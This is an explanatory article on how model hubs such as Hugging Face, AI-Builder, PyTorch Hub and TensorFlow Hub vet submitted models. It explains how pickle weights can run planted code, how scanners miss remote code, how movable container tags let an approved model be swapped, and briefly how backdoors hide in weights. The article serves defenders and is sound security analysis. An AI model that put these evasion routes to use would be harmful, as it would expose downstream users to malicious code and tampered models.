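# What model hubs check before they list third-party models, and what they leave to users

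## What a model submission contains and what a hub can check

People share a machine learning model as a large set of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for using them. Training the weights can take a great deal of computing time and money, so many developers adapt a model that someone else has trained to their own task. They look for such models on a model hub, a site or catalogue where many parties list models for others to find and load. A marketplace is a hub that also handles terms of use or sale. The company Hugging Face runs the largest hub, and its *Hub documentation* gives the hub's size as over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications.

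A downstream user is anyone who loads a listed model or builds a product or another model on it. Most downstream users have never met the model's maker, and few have the time or skill to examine the model, so they rely on whatever the hub's operator has checked. Some operators have staff look at each submission before listing it, while others publish at once and scan the files afterwards. These staff may read only the model's description and never open the files.

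### The record and the artefact

A submission has two parts, a record and an artefact. The record lists the model's name, author, description, licence, declared inputs and outputs, and links. The artefact is what a user loads or runs, which may be a weights file, program code, a dataset or a container image (a package that holds a program and the other software it needs).

Hugging Face stores a model's files and the record describing it together in a repository, a folder with a full history of changes. The record consists mainly of a "model card", which describes the model's uses and limitations, and metadata such as the task, languages and evaluation results. Because Hugging Face stores the files itself, its software can inspect them.

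Other hubs store only a record of the model and a link to its files. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compare five hubs and explain that PyTorch Hub's files, for instance, stay on the code-hosting site GitHub. Whoever controls the linked location can replace the files without changing the record, and the hub's staff may never notice.

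Some records also include an interface specification, a formal description of the messages or arrays that the model accepts and returns. A simple one might list a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels as the input and one label as the output. If the specification is accurate, software can read it and connect the model to other programs.

### How loading a model can run code

Loading a weights file can run code as well as copy numbers into memory if the file is in pickle, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A user might reasonably not expect this, because a weights file looks like data. Pickle became common for model weights because PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, relied on it.

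A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes the dangerous ones. One kind imports a function by name, and another, called REDUCE, calls that function with arguments that also come from the file. The file can contain only the function's name, not its code, but an attacker can name a built-in function such as `exec`, which runs any text it receives as a program, and supply the program as text. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the planted line runs first and the saved data then loads as usual, so the user may see nothing wrong. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the file names a function that passes commands to the operating system. Python's official manual page, *pickle*, warns that the module is not secure and tells users to open only data they trust.

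A hub cannot refuse all files of this kind, because harmless models use the same instructions to rebuild their parts. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about an outside security tool, notes that code found inside model weights is not always malicious. It also notes that pickle is not the only format that can carry code, since "Lambda layers" in Keras, another neural network library, can too.

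In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Qin and colleagues applied nearly the same popularity threshold to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of any age and went by file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories and tested files that lacked a valid scan result. New models have probably moved away from pickle, but the older files can still be downloaded. Many repositories in the 2025 count held both a pickle file and a copy in a safer format.

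PyTorch's developers have tried to make pickle safer with a restricted loader, which permits only a short list of functions and became the default in November 2024. It blocks the obvious attacks, but also some legitimate models. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found 219 (15.4%) with at least one model that the loader would block. Someone who needs such a model has to extend the list or turn the protection off. Sometimes a library's maintainers have already turned it off. In flair, a library for language processing, the loading function does this so that the library's models will work.

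Safetensors, by contrast, is a weights format that stores only arrays of numbers and their labels. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes that lists the arrays in JSON, a plain text format, and the raw numbers follow. The file contains no instructions to carry out, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading it cannot run arbitrary code. By April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face.

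The software that reads safetensors files has also had an outside review. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) records that two of the security firm's consultants examined the library over five days in March 2023. They found no critical flaw leading to code execution, according to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a post by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the review. They did find missing checks that allowed a "polyglot", a single file valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this. EleutherAI concedes in the post that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. A week's work by two people is modest scrutiny for software so widely used, and the format's simplicity is arguably the better reason for confidence.

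Safetensors blocks code execution through pickle, but other routes remain. The most important is remote code, meaning Python files that come with a model and run on the user's machine when the model loads. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains why honest developers need it. A standard library can build a standard model from a configuration file, but a developer who invents a new way of encoding word positions, for example, has to ship the code that uses the weights. Otherwise every user would have to write that code themselves. The paper's example is the language model DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration. When the user loads the model with the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads the Python files it needs and runs them with the same permissions as any other program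 the user starts, even if the weights are in safetensors format.

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories that depended on custom code on five hubs. Hugging Face had 36,697 out of 2,107,935, or 1.74%. The shares were 3.20% on OpenCSG, 4.65% on ModelScope, and 100% on both OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, which had only 16 and 26 repositories. Users can therefore mostly avoid custom code on Hugging Face but not on PyTorch Hub.

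Digregorio and colleagues point out that formats limited to weights shift the trust problem to the code that defines the model, which users must still get from somewhere. They also tested Keras and Skops, two tools that save complete models in JSON-based files and that their makers had presented as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker use a crafted file to run code of their choice. The flaws were in the programs that read the files. JSON contains no instructions, but these programs turned names in the text into calls to real functions.

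A container image is a program that the user intends to run, so an attacker needs no trick to get code running. Hugging Face now hosts container images too. A container normally isolates its program from the rest of the machine, but how much it isolates the program depends on the folders, network connections and permissions that the user grants when starting it.

### Four checks a hub can make

The simplest check is for a person to read the record. A careful reader can tell whether the record is complete and intelligible, whether it names a licence, and whether the model belongs on the hub. A reader who knows the field may also spot implausible claims. However, everything in the record comes from the submitter, and someone who uploads a malicious model can write a complete and plausible description of it.

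A script can validate the record's format by confirming that the submitter has filled in the required fields, the licence is on a known list, the links work and the interface specification follows the rules of its language. This takes little effort, gives the same result every time and is useful because other software will rely on the record. But it is a form of record review, which doesn't involve opening the model files, so if the specification declares an image as input, the script will pass it whether or not the model accepts images.

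An artefact scan is an automated search of the uploaded files for known signs of malware or unsafe content. Antivirus programs compare files with traces of known malware. Pickle scanners list the functions that a file would import, without running its instructions, and mark the suspicious ones. A warning gives the user a reason to look closer. A clean result means only that the scanner did not find the signs it was built to find. Hugging Face calls its import scan "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

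Scanners also flag harmless models and can miss harmful ones. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, a tool that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models and got false alarms for 177 of them, about one in four. Users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them. Scanners can miss harmful code when a model file is an archive with pickle data inside it, because the scanner and the loading library do not always look for that data in the same places. The library may then open data that the scanner never read.

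The new scanner that Qin and colleagues propose follows a file's instructions step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones, and judges a function by how the file uses it instead of by its name alone. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the malicious models used only attacks described in earlier work and one kind the team had discovered itself, so the tests don't show how well the scanner would detect attacks that are still unknown.

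Scanner coverage also has a gap. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners, including PickleScan, on their collection of repositories with custom code, and the scanners reported nothing in the Python code that would run during loading. These tools mainly examine saved model files, but remote code sits in ordinary Python files next to them.

The most demanding check is to run the model. The hub's staff, or a script, load it on an isolated machine, give it a test input and compare the output with the one given in the record. A match shows that the files are complete, the model loads, and it gives the expected output for that input. Monitoring which files and network addresses the program accesses can also expose malicious code that acts at once, but it may miss code that waits a week or first looks for signs of a test machine. Running models also takes computing time and exposes the hub's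 own machines to any malicious code the models contain.

Even a model that passes every test may contain a backdoor, meaning behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only on chosen inputs. An image classifier might label every street sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker. No code is involved, so a malware scanner won't detect the backdoor, and a test will reveal it only if the test images include the sticker.

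### Digests and pinning

Each of these checks applies only to the record or artefact as it was when checked. If somebody later replaces the file, the result doesn't apply to the new one, so users need a way to tell that the file has changed.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes, and it changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

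Suppose that the record holds a digest *h*. A user downloads the file, computes its digest and finds that

SHA-256(file) = *h*.

If the digests match, the user has the exact file the submitter registered, because nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. The match doesn't show that the file is safe, because a pickle file that steals passwords will also match if its author registered it.

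The comparison also depends on where *h* comes from, because an attacker who can change both the file and the record can write in a new digest. It also protects users only if someone makes it. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) warned in their survey of hubs, *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks*, that many open hubs did not properly verify that the file a user downloads is the file the author uploaded. A rogue employee with access to the servers could therefore have altered a model's weights without anyone noticing.

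Pinning means requesting one exact version by its digest or commit identifier, instead of by a name that can later point to different files. A commit is a saved state of a repository, and the version-control program Git computes an identifier for it from its contents. Jiang and colleagues note that Hugging Face's software lets users name a commit when they download a model. If one person on a team has examined that version, everyone who pins it gets the same files, but they also miss later corrections until they switch to a newer version.

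Authors can also sign their commits with a cryptographic key. A signature shows where a file came from but does not guarantee that it is safe, according to Hugging Face's page on pickle.

### Kinds of harm

Malicious code is the most direct danger to downstream users. According to Kellas and colleagues, researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole login credentials, or opened a "reverse shell", a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine.

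A sound model can also become harmful if someone alters or replaces it. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker can take over a trusted author's account, publish an altered copy of a well-known model as an improved version, or tamper with copies kept by mirrors and caches. Jiang and colleagues examined the commit histories of all models on Hugging Face and found that a few maintainers had access to a disproportionate number of repositories, so one stolen password could affect hundreds of models.

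Hidden behaviour in weights is harder to trace. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers planted backdoors that survived fine-tuning, the further training a downstream user does to adapt a model. The person who adapts such a model unknowingly passes the backdoor on. Another attack in that literature, EvilModel, hides the bytes of malware in the weights, and the attacker's code later extracts and assembles them.

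An author needs no technical skill to make a false claim about a model. The stated accuracy may be higher than the model reaches, through carelessness as often as fraud, and Jiang and colleagues could not reproduce the stated performance of many of the models they tested. An uploader can just as easily declare a permissive licence for a model that somebody else made, or for one adapted from a model whose licence forbids commercial use. A company that builds a product on such a model may face a legal claim, and a scan of the files would not have revealed the problem.

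### Open, gated and commercial hubs in 2022

Which of these checks a model undergoes depends first on who may submit one. Jiang and colleagues searched Google for "machine learning model hub" and "deep learning model hub", and kept the eight sites that matched their definition and had accessible documentation. They sorted these hubs into three types: open hubs, which accept any upload; gated hubs, whose staff approve outside submissions; and commercial hubs, which publish only their own staff's models.

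| Hub | Type | Models in 2022 | How users obtained the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Open | 60,904 | The hub's own software |
| TensorFlow Hub | Gated | 1,273 | The hub's own software |
| Model Zoo | Gated | 1,211 | GitHub |
| PyTorch Hub | Gated | 48 | The hub's own software |
| ONNX Model Zoo | Gated | 11 | GitHub |
| Modelhub | Gated | 6 | The hub's own software |
| NVIDIA NGC | Commercial | 450 | The hub's own software |
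| MATLAB Model Hub | Commercial | 60 | The hub's own software |

In the workflow Jiang and colleagues describe, an open hub lists a model without first reviewing it or its uploader, though it does prevent users from changing each other's models without permission. On a gated hub, the author submits a repository, and staff compare it with the hub's criteria and accept or reject it. They examine the model but do not vet the uploader. TensorFlow Hub also required approval for updates, which matters because a reviewed model can change later. A commercial hub also has criteria, but only its staff may submit models.

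Only one of the eight hubs was open, yet it held about 95% of all the models in the table. The imbalance has surely grown. Hugging Face now has over 3 million models, roughly fifty times the 60,904 it had in 2022, and no staff could read that many records, let alone run the models. Some of the other entries are out of date. Digregorio and colleagues report, for example, that TensorFlow Hub became part of Kaggle Models in 2023.

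Jiang and colleagues concluded that gated and commercial hubs avoid many of the risks of an open hub because only a trusted set of people can change the models. They compared the choice to the one between Apple's app store and Android's. Their argument was based on restricted access, which had also kept them from studying what security measures these hubs used in practice. Their description of the gated workflow gives some reason to doubt the conclusion, because staff verify that a submission fits the hub's goals, and a model can fit those goals and still contain malicious code. At a gated hub, a person decides what to list, and that person may have run the model or only read its description.

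## AI-Builder, a European marketplace that stores only references to containers

AI-Builder is a marketplace for AI models packaged as containers. It is part of AI-on-Demand, an EU-funded platform for researchers and companies to share AI tools. AI-Builder is a gated hub, and anyone with an account can submit a model. The marketplace keeps a record of each model, including the address of its container image, but the image itself is stored on someone else's server.

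### From Acumos to AI-Builder

AI-Builder began in AI4EU, a project that the European Commission funded from 2019 to 2021. The developers wanted to let people experiment with AI tools from a catalogue, and they started from Acumos, an open-source marketplace that the Linux Foundation hosts. Acumos itself packages models as containers, and it creates the interface specification when a user adds a model, according to its *Platform Overview*. The AI4EU developers left both jobs to the submitter and called their version AI4EU Experiments.

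As AI4EU came to an end, the software moved to the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, and was named Eclipse Graphene. The site that runs on it was renamed AI-Builder in 2023. In *Final version of the integration result with the AI-on-Demand Platform*, Becker (2024) counted 400 models there in August 2024. Of these, 71 were pipelines, which join several models so that one model's output becomes the next one's input. Becker works at Fraunhofer IAIS, the German research institute that hosted the site, and wrote the report for AI4Media, another EU project, which had contributed 51 of the models.

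AI-Builder still appears to be running in 2026. AI-on-Demand (2025) announced major improvements to it in a December press release and linked to the site. One of the two projects that paid for the platform ended that month, but the other, DeployAI, is funded until December 2027. In July 2026, AI-on-Demand's home page still offered AI-Builder with a "Build now" button. Work on the software also continues, with 607 changes by five people over twelve months, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Graphene*.

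It is less clear whether the marketplace still receives many new models. The text beside the button describes a tool that uses a language model to search and summarise documents, and doesn't mention the marketplace. The home page's total of 118,025 AI models is for AI-on-Demand's wider catalogue. The European Commission's *From fragmented to connected* explains that the platform collects entries from other sites, including Hugging Face.

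### How to submit a model

*Extended version of the integration result with the AI-on-Demand Platform* (Becker, 2023) goes through the submission of a Fraunhofer model that finds objects in images and videos.

The submitter first builds an image with Docker, software that builds container images and runs copies of them, called containers. Fraunhofer's image holds the trained model and a small server program. When the container starts, the server loads the model and waits for a file. After receiving one, it writes a list of the objects it has found, with a position and confidence score for each. The submitter stores the image in a registry, a server for container images. The registry can be public, such as Docker Hub, or the submitter's own.

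Next, the submitter writes the interface specification in Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, a language for defining the fields in a message and their data types. The container must exchange these messages through gRPC, which lets one program call a function in another over a network. A tool turns the protobuf file into code in the submitter's programming language, so the submitter does not have to write the networking code by hand.

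The submitter then creates an account and fills in a form with the model's name, the address of the image, the protobuf file and a licence. Arcada's *Uploading your components to the AI on Demand platform*, a tutorial from a Finnish university, adds that only models the submitter wants to publish need a licence. The model is private at this stage, but its owner can already use it in the Design Studio, a visual editor for dragging models onto a canvas and connecting them into pipelines.

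To make the model public, the owner adds a description and other details, such as the authors' names, and requests publication. A new version goes through the same process, and only the owner can publish one. Steenpass (2021) told workshop participants in *Integrating AI4Media modules into AI4EU Experiments* that integrating a well-prepared model takes less than a day.

### What the reviewers approve

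Acumos users could already publish a model to a company's internal marketplace or to the public one. Acumos' *Managing a Model* specifies that a public listing needs approval from someone with the Publisher role. According to Acumos' *Publishing Models*, Publishers can check a model's contents before publication. In the steps it lists, a Publisher reads the model's details page, then approves or declines the request and gives a reason. No step involves running the model or examining its code. Publishers cannot approve their own models, so a second person looks at every public listing.

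On the European site, a member of the marketplace's governance team reviews each contribution. Becker classes this record review as content moderation and says that it covers "the information to be published on the marketplace", to make sure that the submitter has provided everything necessary.

AI-on-Demand's *AI-Builder*, the platform's introduction for new users, claims more broadly that experts check uploaded resources for quality before publication. It does not define quality or explain how the experts judge it, so a reader could easily assume that somebody has tried the model. Becker's account is better evidence of what happened, at least up to 2023, because it is more specific and comes from the institute that did the reviewing.

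Neither account mentions anyone downloading the image, scanning it for malware, running it or looking at the data behind it. Individual reviewers may have done some of these things, but users have no published reason to assume so. For some models, reviewers would have needed the submitter's help, because an image can sit in a private registry that requires a password, and the record does not need to include that password to be complete.

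### Why the marketplace keeps only addresses

The designers chose not to host any software or data. Becker explains that this lets free and commercial models appear side by side, and that the marketplace's operators do not have to control access or protect intellectual property. A company can advertise its model to everyone and give the image password only to paying customers. Fraunhofer's object detector similarly has one version with a public image and another with a restricted one.

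Submitters can write their programs in any language and with any library, provided that the container communicates through gRPC. In the proposal to the Eclipse Foundation, the developers argue that this gives model providers as much flexibility as possible and makes the models as interoperable as possible, and that the original Acumos design allowed neither.

A third claim is that users avoid lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier's platform. Welss, one of the Fraunhofer developers, points out in the slides *AI4EU Experiments* that the containers are ordinary Docker containers, which people can run without the marketplace. If AI-Builder closed, a user with a copy of the image could still run it.

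There is some evidence for these claims from two cases in which containers ran as parts of systems they were not built for. Becker describes how developers connected a speech-to-text model from AI-Builder to Truly Media, a platform for verifying online content, and how the Italian broadcaster RAI used another model to find names in text. But the Truly Media connection required two new modules to pass requests back and forth. The organisations involved were also partners in AI4Media, so they had a strong incentive to make the attempt work.

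Because AI-Builder stores only references, its operators do not have the container images. To scan one, they would have to fetch it from its registry, and fetch it again whenever it changed.

### Data brokers

AI-Builder treats datasets in the same way. The provider writes and submits a "data broker", a container that supplies data to the other containers in a pipeline, rather than the dataset itself. The data may be inside the broker's image or on a remote server that the broker contacts when it runs.

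In one pipeline from the Romanian project MindBugs Discovery, a data broker supplies labeled statements, and the next container uses them to train a fake news classifier. Developers can train on different statements by changing only the broker. This setup also lets the provider keep confidential or licensed data on its own server.

A reviewer, though, sees only a description of the data and a specification of the messages in which the data will arrive. The specification might require a text and a label for each item, but the reviewer cannot tell from it whether the labels are correct, whether the provider had the right to share the texts, or whether the texts contain personal information. If the source is remote, the provider can also change the data at any time without changing the broker or its record.

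In the Eclipse Foundation's *New Markdown document for the Container Specification*, a developer proposed adding information about the dataset to the rules for data brokers. Reviewers would then have more to read, but the provider would presumably write it.

### Where the containers run

Graphene does not run any models itself. The developers' proposal cites "security and scalability reasons" without elaborating. Presumably the developers wanted to keep strangers' containers off the marketplace's servers and avoid needing more computing power with every new user.

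The user exports a pipeline and runs it on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers on one or more machines. Welss presents this as an advantage for people with sensitive data, because the machines can be private and the data never has to leave them. Running the containers on the user's machines makes the marketplace's servers safer, but it also puts containers that nobody may have examined on the same network as the user's sensitive data.

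Users without machines of their own can run a pipeline at the press of a button in the AI-Lab Playground, a separate service provided by KI.NRW, which promotes AI in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Becker notes that every container image in the pipeline has to be publicly accessible and that, in 2024, the playground had no graphics processors, which many video models need to run at a reasonable speed. Trying a model there keeps it off the user's own computer but does not protect the pictures or recordings the user uploads, because the model has to read them to work.

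Pipelines increase the exposure because they often combine containers from several authors. In the object detection tutorial, Becker tells users to connect all the modules to one shared folder, which holds both the submitted files and the results. A module meant only to display results can therefore probably also read the original files, and one malicious module could copy everything that passes through the pipeline.

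### One specification, two programs

The protobuf file is the most technical part of the record, and it may look like evidence about how the model behaves. A small example shows how little it can establish. Suppose that a submitter offers a program that names the main object in a picture:

```
message Image { bytes content = 1; }
message Label { string name = 1; }

service Classifier {
  rpc Classify(Image) returns (Label);
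}
```

The first line defines a message called Image, whose one field holds raw bytes. The second defines a message called Label, which holds text. The service has one function, Classify, which takes an Image and returns a Label. The number 1 identifies the field when a program sends the message.

A developer writes a program that receives a picture of a cat, runs a neural network on it and returns "cat". Another developer adds a line that first sends a copy of every picture to a server abroad, and the program still returns "cat". Both versions accept an Image and return a Label, so both fully meet the specification, and a reviewer who reads their records will find no difference between them.

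The Design Studio would accept both programs too. Its check comes from Acumos, and Acumos' *Model Composition* explains that it compares the message one model outputs with the message the next takes as input. This stops a user from feeding text to a model that takes pictures, which helps someone assembling a pipeline of ten parts. The check covers only the form of the messages, so a program that returned "cat" for every picture would also pass.

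A tester who ran both programs on a test picture couldn't tell them apart by their answers alone either. The tester would have to watch the network connections or read the code inside the container image. If the program doesn't need the internet, a user can stop this particular leak by blocking its access.

Real specifications can leave out even more. Welss shows one for a news classifier that users can train themselves. The training function takes two file names as plain text, one for the training data and one for the labels. The specification does not describe what is in those files or what else the container does with them.

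Reading a specification still catches mistakes and clumsy attacks, though not careful attacks. A reviewer can check whether it matches the description, and may ask why a program described as labelling pictures also takes a user name and password as input.

### Tags that point to new contents

Even if a reviewer went further and downloaded the image, read its code and found nothing wrong, the approval could become useless within days because of how the record identifies the image.

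In Arcada's tutorial, submitters enter the address as a repository, an image name and a tag, for example `anna/classifier:1.0`. The tag, here `1.0`, is a label that the repository's owner can usually move from one image to another, even though it looks like a version number. On Monday Anna uploads the genuine classifier with the tag 1.0 and submits it, and on Tuesday the reviewer approves it. On Thursday she uploads the program that copies pictures, also with the tag 1.0. The marketplace record does not change, so there is nothing new to review, but anyone who downloads the image from then on gets the second program.

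Someone who steals Anna's registry password can do the same, and she may not notice for some time. An honest developer can also cause trouble by fixing a bug and reusing the tag, because the fix may change the model's answers.

The tag `latest` is especially unreliable because developers commonly move it to each new release. Becker's tutorial uses this tag in the command for starting the object detector, so two readers who follow the tutorial a year apart may run different programs. The same problem affects attempts to repeat an experiment. In 2024 Becker reported a demonstration of reproducibility in which two people independently built the same music detection pipeline from the same models. This showed that two people can assemble identical records, but the pipelines will behave identically later only if the images behind the tags also stay the same.

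AI-Builder's rule that a new version needs a new submission does not close this gap. The rule applies only when the owner chooses to register a new version in the marketplace, but tags are moved in the registry, which is outside the marketplace.

Storing a digest would close this gap. Docker also accepts addresses like `anna/classifier@sha256:` followed by the 64 characters of the digest. If the record held this address on Tuesday, users would still get the old image after Anna's upload on Thursday. If she deleted the old image, the download would fail and users would know that something had changed. To offer the new program, she would have to submit a new address, which would give the reviewers another chance to check it. Arcada's instructions cover only addresses with tags. For public images, the marketplace's software could look up the digest at approval and store it, with no extra work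 for the submitter.

Even then, the digest covers only what is inside the image. Fraunhofer's detector stores its weights in the image, so a digest would pin both the weights and the code. Some containers download their weights when they start, and whoever controls that download can change the model without changing the digest. A data broker with a remote source has the same weakness, so its users would also need a digest of the dataset.

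## PyTorch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, where reviewers receive a documentation page

PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and MindSpore Hub each belong to a software library for building neural networks, and their submission processes are nearly the same. The contributor writes a documentation page for the model and sends it to the hub's maintainers for approval, while the model stays where the contributor stored it. The hubs differ in how strictly they link the approved page to one version of the model.

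### Submitting a model to PyTorch Hub

PyTorch (2019) launched its hub with a post explaining that many research papers came with code and trained weights, but readers still had to work out how to use them. The developers wanted to reduce that work to a single command.

A contributor keeps the model's code in a public GitHub repository and adds a Python file named `hubconf.py`. This file lists the other software the model needs and defines one or more "entry points", functions that build and return a model. The weights can be in the same repository or on any other server. According to the launch post, the contributor is responsible for hosting them.

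The contributor then proposes a change, called a pull request, to a separate repository run by PyTorch's maintainers, who can accept or refuse it. According to PyTorch's instructions for contributors, the pull request contains a page written from a template in Markdown, a simple text format for web pages. It does not include the model's code or weights. If the maintainers accept the pull request, the page appears on PyTorch's website within 24 hours.

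In the launch post, the PyTorch team promised to select "high-quality, easily-reproducible, maximally-beneficial models". It reserved the right to ask for changes and to reject low-quality models. It would also reject models trained on private data, though a reviewer would usually have to take the contributor's word for what the data was. The post does not define quality or mention security. The team also planned to let users vote models up or down.

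An automated test goes further than AI-Builder's record review by joining all the sample code on the new page into one program and running it with the latest release of PyTorch. Sample code normally loads the model, so the test catches a broken link or a misspelt function name. But the contributor writes the sample, and the instructions include no step for comparing the model's output with expected output or checking what else the program does.

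PyTorch's reviewers can read the code more easily than AI-Builder's can, because it is plain Python on a public website and they don't have to download and unpack a container image. The published instructions don't require anyone to read it.

The list of approved models has hardly grown in recent years. As of May 2025, nobody had changed the submission repository since April 2024, and Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the hub's 26 model repositories dated from after September 2022. But PyTorch still includes the loading function, which works for far more than the listed models.

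### What happens when a user loads a model

Suppose that Anna has put a cat classifier in the GitHub repository `anna/cats`, and a user types:

```
model = torch.hub.load('anna/cats', 'cat_finder')
```

In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub*, the loader first splits the name in this line into an owner, `anna`, and a repository, `cats`. The user can also name a branch or tag after a colon, as in `anna/cats:v1`. A branch moves to each new commit made on it, while a tag normally stays on one commit. If the user names neither, the loader uses the branch `main`, or `master` if there is no `main`.

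The loader then checks whether the user trusts the repository. If so, it looks for an earlier download in the cache, a folder on the user's computer, and uses any copy it finds. If it finds none, it confirms that the branch or tag belongs to Anna's repository, downloads the whole repository from GitHub as a zip file and unpacks it.

Next, Python runs `hubconf.py` from top to bottom, which defines the functions in it. The loader then looks up `cat_finder` and calls it. That function builds the network, usually downloads the weights, and returns the finished model.

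Any command that Anna puts outside the functions in `hubconf.py` therefore runs before the loader looks for the model. Two commands that seem harmless also run `hubconf.py`: `torch.hub.list`, which lists a repository's models, and `torch.hub.help`, which displays the instructions for one of them. For a user who only wants to read about the model, opening the file on GitHub's website is safer.

The loader never checks PyTorch Hub's list of approved models. It would load `anna/cats` in the same way if Anna had never sent a pull request, or if the maintainers had refused it. Digregorio and colleagues report that the loader accepts any public repository and PyTorch Hub performs no automated security scans or integrity checks.

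The weights often come from another server, and PyTorch provides a function for downloading them. The official manual page, *torch.hub* (2025), lists two protections in this function that are off by default. The first, `check_hash`, checks that the file's SHA-256 digest starts with the characters given in the file's name, such as `5c106cde` in `resnet18-5c106cde.pth`. Eight characters are enough to reveal a damaged download but not to stop a determined attacker. They allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so an ordinary computer could probably find a malicious file with the same eight characters within hours.

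The second protection, `weights_only`, turns on PyTorch's restricted pickle loader. The general loading function now uses this loader by default, as PyTorch announced in *BC-Breaking Change*, but the hub's download function does not. Neither setting protects a user against Anna, because her code is already running by the time either takes effect. They would help if somebody else broke into the server that holds her weights and replaced the file.

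### The trust_repo prompt

In its early years, PyTorch Hub's loader ran a repository's code without prompting the user. PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement*, a note accompanying a code change, acknowledges that the loader was designed on the assumption that users trusted the repository. In version 1.12, the developers added a setting called `trust_repo` to make users aware of the risk.

With `trust_repo=False`, the loader always asks the user for confirmation. With `"check"`, it asks only about repositories the user has not yet trusted, and with `True` it doesn't ask. To avoid breaking existing programs, the developers first set the default to `None`, which displayed a warning and ran the code anyway. They planned to make `"check"` the default in version 2.0 but did so only in version 2.11, in March 2026. According to PyTorch's release notes for that version, the old default would "silently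 download and run code from untrusted repositories with only a warning".

Since that change, someone who loads `anna/cats` for the first time has to confirm that they trust the repository and want to add it to "the trusted list of repositories", a text file on their own computer. The same prompt appears for an outside contributor's model whether or not PyTorch Hub's maintainers have approved it, though a user could easily mistake the list for PyTorch Hub's list of approved models.

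The code as it stood before version 2.11 treated some repositories as trusted without asking the user. These included everything from four GitHub accounts, among them `pytorch` and `facebookresearch`, and any repository branch already in the cache. According to a comment in the code, the cache rule was meant to make the new setting less disruptive. If newer versions have kept the rule, PyTorch will not ask users about code they downloaded under the old default.

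The user's answer also applies to the repository's name, not to a particular version. Suppose the user trusts `anna/cats` in May, and a thief steals Anna's password in June and replaces the code. If the user downloads a fresh copy in July, the thief's code will run without another prompt.

The prompt appears before the download and names only the repository, so it gives the user little basis for a decision. Its main value is probably to make people realise that a stranger's code is about to run. Nobody can answer the prompt when a program runs unattended on a server, so the developer has a strong reason to set `trust_repo=True`, which hides the prompt from everyone who uses the program.

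PyTorch's general security advice, in *SECURITY.md*, is blunter than the hub's manual page. It warns that models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It tells users to be careful about who wrote the code and preferably to check its origin or its checksums, which include digests. PyTorch Hub does not require its pages to include a digest.

### Why two studies describe PyTorch Hub differently

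In 2022, Jiang and colleagues looked at how a model gets onto PyTorch Hub's list, which requires a maintainer's approval, and classed the hub as gated. The hub had changed little three years later, but Digregorio and colleagues looked at what happens when somebody loads a model, which doesn't involve the list. They concluded that the hub has no protections of its own and leaves responsibility entirely to the user.

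Both descriptions are accurate, but the later one is more useful to someone deciding whether to run a model. People who choose a model on PyTorch's website get some benefit from the maintainers' selection, but those who copy a loading command from a blog post or a chatbot's answer may get none, and the command looks much the same in both cases.

On PyTorch Hub, the maintainers control changes to the documentation pages, but each repository's owner can change the model at any time. This also weakens Jiang and colleagues' argument that gated hubs are safer because only trusted people can change the models. The launch post presented the owners' control as a benefit, since they could fix bugs without preparing a new release and users would get "the freshest available models". An automated analysis by Siddiq and colleagues flagged possible weaknesses in the code of 12 of the 26 listed repositories.

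### TensorFlow Hub's checks

TensorFlow Hub, which served users of Google's machine learning library TensorFlow, also received its documentation pages through pull requests. The Japanese edition of its guide for contributors, *モデルドキュメントの作成* ("Creating model documentation"), describes the format. A page began with the names of the publisher and model, the version number and a one-sentence description. Some metadata followed, then a longer text, ideally with sample code and an account of how the contributor had trained the model.

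TensorFlow Hub required four metadata fields for an ordinary TensorFlow model. Three gave the task type (such as image classification), the model's format, and whether users could fine-tune it. The fourth, `asset-path`, gave the web address of an archive containing the model. The archive had to be publicly readable, so TensorFlow's reviewers could always download the model, which was not true of every container on AI-Builder. The licence was optional, and if the contributor left it out, the hub assumed the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users might therefore believe they had a permission that the model's owner had never considered.

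According to TensorFlow's *Submit a pull request*, maintainers would review a page only after it had passed automated checks of the files' format. First-time contributors needed a maintainer's approval to start these checks, so the guide suggested beginning with a small contribution, such as correcting a typo.

The validator script did little with the model itself. Its `validate_asset_path()` function checked that the page gave exactly one address, with the right ending. It also rejected links to GitHub's release downloads, because GitHub does not allow automated programs to fetch them.

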